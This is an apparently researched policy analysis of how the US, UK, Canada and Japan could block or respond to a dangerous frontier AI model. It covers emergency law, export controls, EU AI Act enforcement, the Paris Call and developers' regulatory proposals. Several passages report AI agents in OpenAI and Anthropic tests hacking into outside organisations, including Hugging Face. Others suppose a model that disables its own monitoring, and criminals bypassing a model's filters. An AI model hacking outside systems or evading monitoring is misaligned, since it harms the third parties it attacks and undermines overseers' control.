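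British ministers would have two laws to consider. One is the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, which lets them review a "trigger event", such as someone gaining control of a company or an asset, that may endanger national security. The act counts algorithms and software as assets, so it can cover an AI model. But a developer that releases its own model is not acquiring anything. To use the act, ministers would have to treat each British customer's subscription as an acquisition. Guidance from Lancaster University explains that gaining a right to use an asset can count as one, but applying this to a product with thousands of customers would be absurd, and the act exempts private consumers.

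In 2022 ministers used the act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They have not used it against the release of a frontier model, and the system is built for far fewer cases. The law firm Ashurst counts 1,079 notified deals in one period, of which officials called in 49 for detailed assessment.

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* is much broader. Ministers can make temporary emergency regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament, if they are satisfied that the measures are proportionate and compatible with human rights. They could use these to order British businesses to stop using a model. But an emergency must have happened or be about to happen, and on day 30 the developer can say that its filters will prevent one. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* calls the powers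 a "last resort", and no government has used them, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants strong legal powers designed for AI emergencies, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

Canada's Emergencies Act has similar limits. The government must show that the situation is urgent and that no other Canadian law can deal with it effectively, and it must quickly ask Parliament to confirm the declaration. It has used the act once, against protesters who blockaded Ottawa and border crossings in 2022. The act can make private companies cooperate, as it did when banks had to freeze some protesters' accounts. But in 2024 a federal judge ruled that invoking it had been unreasonable. After that ruling, a government would be unlikely to invoke the act over a test result.

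The Investment Canada Act lets ministers block or undo foreign investments that could harm national security, but selling a chatbot subscription from California is not an investment in Canada. In November 2024, the government used the act to order TikTok to close its Canadian business, though Canadians could still use the app. A similar order against an AI developer might close its Toronto office and leave the dangerous model online.

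Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act controls exports of sensitive technology and foreign investment in sensitive industries. Neither part fits an American company that sells access to Japanese customers over the internet. The act's sanctions powers come closer. If the Cabinet decides that Japan's peace and security require it, the government can make residents get permission for service transactions with people abroad, which in principle could include paying for an American model. Japan has used these powers against states such as North Korea and Russia but not, in any known case, against a frontier model. Using them against a company from its main ally would be politically extraordinary.

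### Release day and the week after

On the morning of 21 January, the American government could still send its letter, and the developer would probably withdraw the model everywhere, as Anthropic did. The other three governments could ask the developer to leave their countries out of the launch. It might agree, particularly if it valued its contracts with them, but none of the three has an ordinary law that would force it to. If the release goes ahead, the developer must publish the risk summary required by California and New York, and officials in Ottawa or Tokyo might learn of the danger from that summary.

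Suppose that by 28 January, criminals have bypassed the filters and cut off water to one city in each country. Twelve people are dead or seriously injured, and the damage comes to $400 million. Both figures are below the states' thresholds, so the developer may not have to report the attack.

Emergency law would now be much easier to use. British ministers could cite an actual disaster and order internet providers to block the service. Canada could argue that the attacks endangered lives and that its existing laws were too slow. Japan could advise the company, or impose the service controls if the Cabinet was willing. These blocks would not stop attackers from using the model through another country.

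The quickest way to protect all four countries would be for the developer to shut down the model, either voluntarily or under pressure from the Commerce Department. The British, Canadian and Japanese governments could then be protected by a decision they had no part in, or be left waiting while the US government weighed its own concerns.

Police in each country could pursue the criminals, and victims could sue the developer for negligence. State attorneys general could also use the general consumer-protection and nuisance laws that California and Florida have used against OpenAI. Foreign victims would have more trouble collecting damages, especially from a company with few assets in their country. A developer would not be fined under federal law merely for releasing a model that the developer's own tests had shown to be dangerous.

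### If the developer were based in the country concerned

If the company moved to London, Toronto or Tokyo, local officials could reach its staff and assets but would gain little extra legal power. They still could not forbid the release on day 30, because they would have no legal grounds to stop it.

A British developer would be the easiest to control once an emergency had begun, because ministers could order it to turn the model off rather than merely block access. Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal "kill switch" for rogue AI systems* describes a proposed amendment that would go further, requiring British data centres to install equipment for government-directed shutdowns and rehearse using it. This requirement would not help if the developer rented computers abroad, for example in Texas.

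The Canadian government could threaten to withdraw contracts or funding, which would matter more to a company like Cohere than to OpenAI. Japanese ministries would be the most likely to succeed without new law, because a domestic company has many reasons to follow their guidance. Japan could also require the developer to get an export permit to send controlled technology abroad, though this would not prevent a release inside Japan.

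The American government would lose some of its advantage. It could restrict the use of a foreign model at home, and it might put pressure on a developer that used American chips or data centres. But it could not count on a letter to the company to shut the model down worldwide.

### If the model were a Chinese open-weight release

Suppose instead that a Chinese company publishes the weights on 21 January. Probably none of the four governments would see the model beforehand. On release day, the Canadian and Japanese institutes could download and test it as easily as AISI or CAISI, without the developer's permission. Canada and Japan would gain the most from the open release because they usually have the least access to models, but their tests would come too late to prevent it.

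The United States has a better legal argument against this model than against an American one. Harvard Law Review explains that a federal order on foreign information technology was designed for imports, which made it a poor fit for Fable 5. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its powers under that order to ban sales of software from the Russian security company Kaspersky. Officials could try the same against a Chinese AI service, although there is a good argument that freely published weights are protected informational material.

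The US government has also considered using the Entity List, which restricts what companies may supply to listed foreign organisations without a licence. In June, a government panel approved adding DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials were considering limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings instead. By mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over claims that it copied American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

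Even a complete ban would mostly restrain law-abiding companies, since criminals could keep their copies. A week after release, all four governments would be doing much the same work: finding the flaws the model exploits, helping water companies fix them, and looking for the attackers.

### The four countries compared

The table covers the original case, a closed American model, as of early December 2026. It leaves out bills that have not passed.

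| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Find out what developers are building** | Mostly voluntary; a disputed federal power to demand information; disclosure under state laws | Voluntary, through AISI | Whatever developers or allies share | Can inquire, but no penalty for refusing |
| **Test before release** | CAISI and security agencies, if the developer agrees | AISI, if the developer agrees and Washington does not object | An institute with no right of access | An institute with no right of access |
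| **Stop or restrict a model** | Export-control letter, used once; informal requests | Emergency regulations as a last resort, never used | Emergencies Act, never used on AI | Advice; sanctions powers only by a long stretch |
| **Punish or compensate after harm** | State fines and lawsuits; general federal law | General law | General law, including British Columbia's suit | General law; no penalties in the AI Promotion Act |
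| **Exercise authority over developers abroad** | Strong over chips, weaker over models | Weak beyond the British market | Weak beyond the Canadian market | Weak beyond the Japanese market |
| **Rules set in advance** | In the states, but not for federal intervention | No binding rules for frontier models | Voluntary code only | Published guidelines without penalties |
| **Court review** | Yes, but an order can end before a ruling; requests are hard to challenge | Yes for emergency regulations; little to review in a voluntary request | Yes, as the 2024 emergency ruling showed | Yes for formal orders; difficult for informal guidance |

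## Arguments for and against binding oversight

None of the four governments has an ordinary law for stopping a dangerous model before release. Supporters of binding national rules think a country without them has already given up much of its control over frontier AI. Opponents think governments already have enough power and that new rules would mostly add cost and delay. The European Union has enforced a binding law on general-purpose models since August 2026, which provides some evidence on the dispute.

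### The case for binding rules

Without binding rules, a government learns only what developers choose to tell it. It can test their models only with their consent, and their home government can interrupt the testing. Developers' promises are also least reliable when competition is fiercest, because caution puts them at a greater disadvantage when a rival is about to release a better model. Byrne's House of Commons committee holds roughly this view, as do Americans for Responsible Innovation, Tom Wheeler and, in its public proposals, Anthropic.

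The events of 2026 support the points about information and access. According to California's complaint, OpenAI did not tell the public about most of its testing incidents, and AISI temporarily lost access to new American models at the White House's request.

The competition argument is harder to test. Suppose two developers each need two more months to stop a model from disabling its own monitoring. Neither loses customers to the other if both wait, but a developer that waits alone loses two months of sales and perhaps some customers for good. Each therefore has a reason to release early, even if both would rather wait. A law that punishes early release removes that reason. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals were still releasing models, so a developer can hold back alone, at least for a few weeks and with state attorneys general watching.

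Opponents can reply that a law does not guarantee better information. California's reporting law, for example, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, though that is a reason to lower the threshold, not to have no law. The worry behind Britain's voluntary system is that compulsion would make developers less frank with testers. This objection is more serious because a better-drafted statute might not remove it.

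### The case against them

David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg, Evan Solomon and the Cato Institute have each made parts of the argument against binding oversight. General laws on fraud, negligence, hacking and exports already apply to AI companies, and in June the Commerce Department took two models offline with a letter. Rules written for this year's models may not cover the dangers of next year's. Officials know less than the engineers they would supervise, so they may forbid harmless models and approve dangerous ones. Developers can build their models in another country if the rules are burdensome enough.

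In the water-company example, general powers were much more useful after the attack than before the release. Export control can work earlier, but only because it gives officials wide discretion, which opponents of regulation usually dislike. Adam Thierer, for instance, objected that the administration's informal licensing could be arbitrary. People who hold that view cannot easily treat officials' emergency powers as a good substitute for rules.

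A computing threshold can be out of date within a year or two, but a duty to report a break-in within 72 hours is likely to last longer because it depends much less on how developers train their models. Legislators can also let a regulator update the details. For example, New York's office can write new reporting rules, and the European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold without a new law.

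Officials know less than developers partly because developers are not required to tell them more. A disclosure duty would help with that, but governments would still need specialists like those at AISI to interpret what they receive.

### What the EU AI Act has changed

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

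Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act.

The European Commission's AI Office could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

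The EU has also set out in writing how it will use these powers. A regulation in force since 10 August covers how developers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings before a fine (the text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Anthropic had no comparable written procedures to rely on when it received the Commerce Department's letter in June.

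The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

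That summer's break-ins were the clearest test of the law. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked into outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to its earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the act, whereas California had no right to a report of the same incident.

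Supporters of binding rules have a good case that such rules help governments obtain information. When Japan's government received no cooperation with its voluntary inquiry, it had to start drafting a new law, whereas the European Commission's AI Office could require cooperation. But the companies' answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission has learned much that OpenAI and Anthropic had not already told the UK's AISI or the US's CAISI.

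The evidence on control is weaker. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, there were no reports of the Commission fining a developer or removing a model. An order to withdraw a closed model would protect European customers from misuse of their own accounts, but would not stop an agent in California from attacking a European server.

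The law may not cover such an agent, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, that this exemption covers the labs' testing. But it may not cover all of the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI began them on 8 July and released GPT-5.6 the next day, and some of the agents ran on a version of that model. If OpenAI put the model on sale in Europe straight away, part of the testing involved a product already on the market. Virkkunen maintains that the existing law can deal with rogue systems (Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026)), but no court has ruled on the question.

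The AI Office also needs enough experts to use its powers. The Commission has appointed 60 independent specialists to a scientific panel (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). A simple majority of them can issue an alert about a model, which allows the AI Office to demand documents or evaluate the model. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within the EU that enforcement is too slow and under-resourced. In late November, civil-society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

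### What rules cost and where developers go

Most published estimates of the EU AI Act's cost concern high-risk uses, such as hiring software, rather than frontier models. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, predicted that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the think tank had misread it. The study's estimate of about 17% in extra costs applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that had none of the required procedures.

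Leading frontier developers already test their models and publish safety frameworks, so they are in a better position to comply with binding oversight. Suppose that complying with a frontier law takes 40 specialists and costs $20 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a developer earning $2 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million. The cost objection is therefore much stronger against a law that covers small companies than against one with a revenue threshold like California's.

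Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), shows how broad rules can harm small companies. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps may have been bad for privacy, which the law was meant to protect, but the study is still a reason for caution about broad rules. App makers differ from frontier developers in one respect, because they could drop a small product at little cost, while a company that has spent billions on a model needs customers in every large market.

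Little evidence suggests that frontier developers choose locations with the lightest rules. Britain, Canada and Japan have no binding frontier law, yet none has a frontier developer of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco under SB 53, but its duties are light and less than a year old, so this does not prove that they would stay under a licensing system. So far, money, chips and skilled staff seem to matter much more than the rules.

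Developers have threatened to leave a market or delayed releases there more often than they have moved their research. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. In 2024 Meta decided against an EU release of a model that could interpret images, citing unpredictable regulation. Such decisions leave European users without products, and the harm would be greater in a smaller market such as Canada, which a company could leave with less loss of business.

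### Competition with China

American opponents of regulation often warn that it would give China the lead. Ted Cruz cited the race with China when he blocked Mark Warner's bill in September. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could end the United States' lead.

The warning is worth taking seriously because the best Chinese open-weight model is only about half a year behind in cyber capability. But delaying a release by a month need not delay research by a month, since the developer can use the model internally and train the next one while officials test it. If a developer released three models in a year and officials held each for a month, the public would get each model a month late, but the delays would not add up to three months. The developer would lose a month's income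 from each model, and some customers might try a Chinese one while they waited. A ban on training, like the pause Sanders and Casar want, would do far more to help Chinese developers catch up.

China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. Chinese developers came close to the frontier while following these rules, so compulsory checks do not necessarily stop an industry from growing. But the assessments mostly cover politically sensitive and other forbidden content, and research that a company keeps to itself is exempt, so they are weak evidence of how much a serious test for hacking or loss of control would burden an American developer.

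Beijing may be moving closer to rules of that kind. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements make it harder to assume that China will race ahead without limits, although official warnings don't guarantee enforcement.

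After a September summit, the United States also announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account of the talks, called for AI to stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks included this.

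Without a written agreement or a way to verify compliance, neither government can rely on the other's restraint, so the talks do not yet resolve Cruz's concern. But they do show a problem with citing China as a reason to have no domestic law. If Trump and Xi ever agreed on a limit, each would have to enforce it on his own country's developers, and no US statute gives Trump the power to do so.

### The Paris Call

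The same difficulty affects broader agreements. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promise to work on a common way of evaluating frontier models, to publish non-sensitive findings, and to warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover tests like the ones that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

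Sources differ on which governments signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, including Canada, and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. But Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reports that Prime Minister Takaichi did not sign. Ziegler may have used the earlier list, since the Canadian page said the declaration was still open to new endorsements. The wording also changed between the two versions, and only the Dutch one lists verification among the urgent priorities.

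OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Bessent took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Developers agree to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they would presumably decide when that is.

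The Call depends on national law, so it cannot replace it. Its signatories commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. France has the AI Act, but Canada has no authority with safety standards for frontier models, so a developer there could meet this commitment without changing anything. The Call also asks governments to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage across borders, both of which usually require legislation.

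The Call could still help countries with little access to models. If AISI and developers published evaluations in the same format, as it proposes, Canadian and Japanese officials could compare models they had never tested. Shared incident alerts might also have shortened Australia's twelve-week wait for news of the Medicare intrusion. But a government would have no remedy if a developer failed to send an alert.

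Other efforts face the same resistance. Finland and Norway have led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports the initiative, and 20 other countries have signed it. Virkkunen has promised to keep pursuing a global agreement even though the Trump administration opposes international regulation. A monitoring body would need information from developers, most of which are in the two countries that did not sign the Paris Call.

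### Why developers ask for rules

Five large American developers have published views on how governments should regulate them, and Pielemeier and colleagues compare the proposals.

| Developer | Stopping a release | Outside checks | Other laws and countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block those with a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random | Federal law should override state law only if it is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal; possible treaty with China on recursive self-improvement |
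| OpenAI | CAISI would become the main testing body; no position on whether it could halt a release | Independent audits | State laws would lead towards a national standard |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to a new industry-funded body | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position on preemption |
| Microsoft | A regulator would license models and data centres, under a 2023 proposal | Testing as part of licensing | Criticises the present patchwork |
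| Meta | No review before release; government would get partly trained models and technical staff during training | None mentioned | Cooperation between American developers and their government |

Competition is the best public-spirited reason for these requests. A developer that believes its next model needs more work may be unable to delay release unless its rivals must do the work too. A rule that binds every developer lets it be careful without losing customers. Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for the industry to slow down together.

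Developers also have commercial reasons to support binding oversight. After the June order, a company that fears suddenly losing its main product would greatly value a predictable process. One national standard would be cheaper to comply with than several state laws. A company that had followed official rules could also cite that in court if its model later hurt someone. These reasons help explain why most companies ask for a regulator whose demands they could already meet, but they do not make the proposals bad.

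The companies' detailed proposals are often milder than their public positions. Anthropic supports an agency that can block a release, but its draft bill would have required the government to convince a court first. Google's system relies on developers to certify themselves. Meta opposes review, but its idea of giving officials a model during training would let them learn about a danger earlier than under CAISI's tests, although they would have no power to act on it.

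Smaller rivals suspect that the leaders want rules that would protect their position. Pielemeier and colleagues cite Cohere, the Canadian developer, as one competitor that has objected. The suspicion is reasonable, because the largest developers may choose tests that suit their own methods if they help to write them, and fixed compliance costs hurt small companies more. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides a precedent. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that after it took effect, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and the market for those suppliers became more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

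A narrow law like California's, which does not cover Cohere's present models, could avoid most of this. The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower, so a company that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the extra European duties but would not count as a frontier developer in California. A threshold like Europe's or an expensive licence would pose a greater risk to Cohere than a duty to report serious incidents. The company has signed both the EU's code of practice and the Paris Call, so it evidently does not object to every safety commitment.

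### Institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with people on both sides who centre policy on the models themselves. All three accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. If AI designed a hundred promising drugs tomorrow, for example, hospitals would still need years of clinical trials to find out which ones worked.

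They conclude that institutions need serious reform, which neither a ban on new AI nor faster technical progress would achieve. They also want AI policy to make resilience central, so that society can withstand and recover from harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so preventing their spread cannot be the main defence. In the water-company example, a resilient utility would have fixed its software, separated its pumps from the internet and practised running them by hand. Those precautions would work against a closed American model, a Chinese open-weight one or a human hacker.

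A strong argument against relying on a licensing law to keep a country safe is that no British or Canadian regulator can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Both governments can, however, help water companies prepare for misuse of those models. With such preparation, safety depends less on officials judging every model correctly before release.

Slow adoption is less reassuring when it comes to attacks. A hospital has to retrain staff and change its procedures before it can benefit from AI, but it can be attacked without adopting anything. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days of OpenAI starting its tests. Small organisations may also be unable to repair their systems as quickly as new models become able to break into them.

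Resilience also depends on information. A water company needs to know that a model can attack its control systems before criminals find out, and in December 2026 the developer would usually be the first to know. Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad set of defences, so their position does not rule out a legal duty to report dangerous capabilities. Governments may also need legislation to make companies prepare, as Britain is attempting with security rules for health, energy and water.
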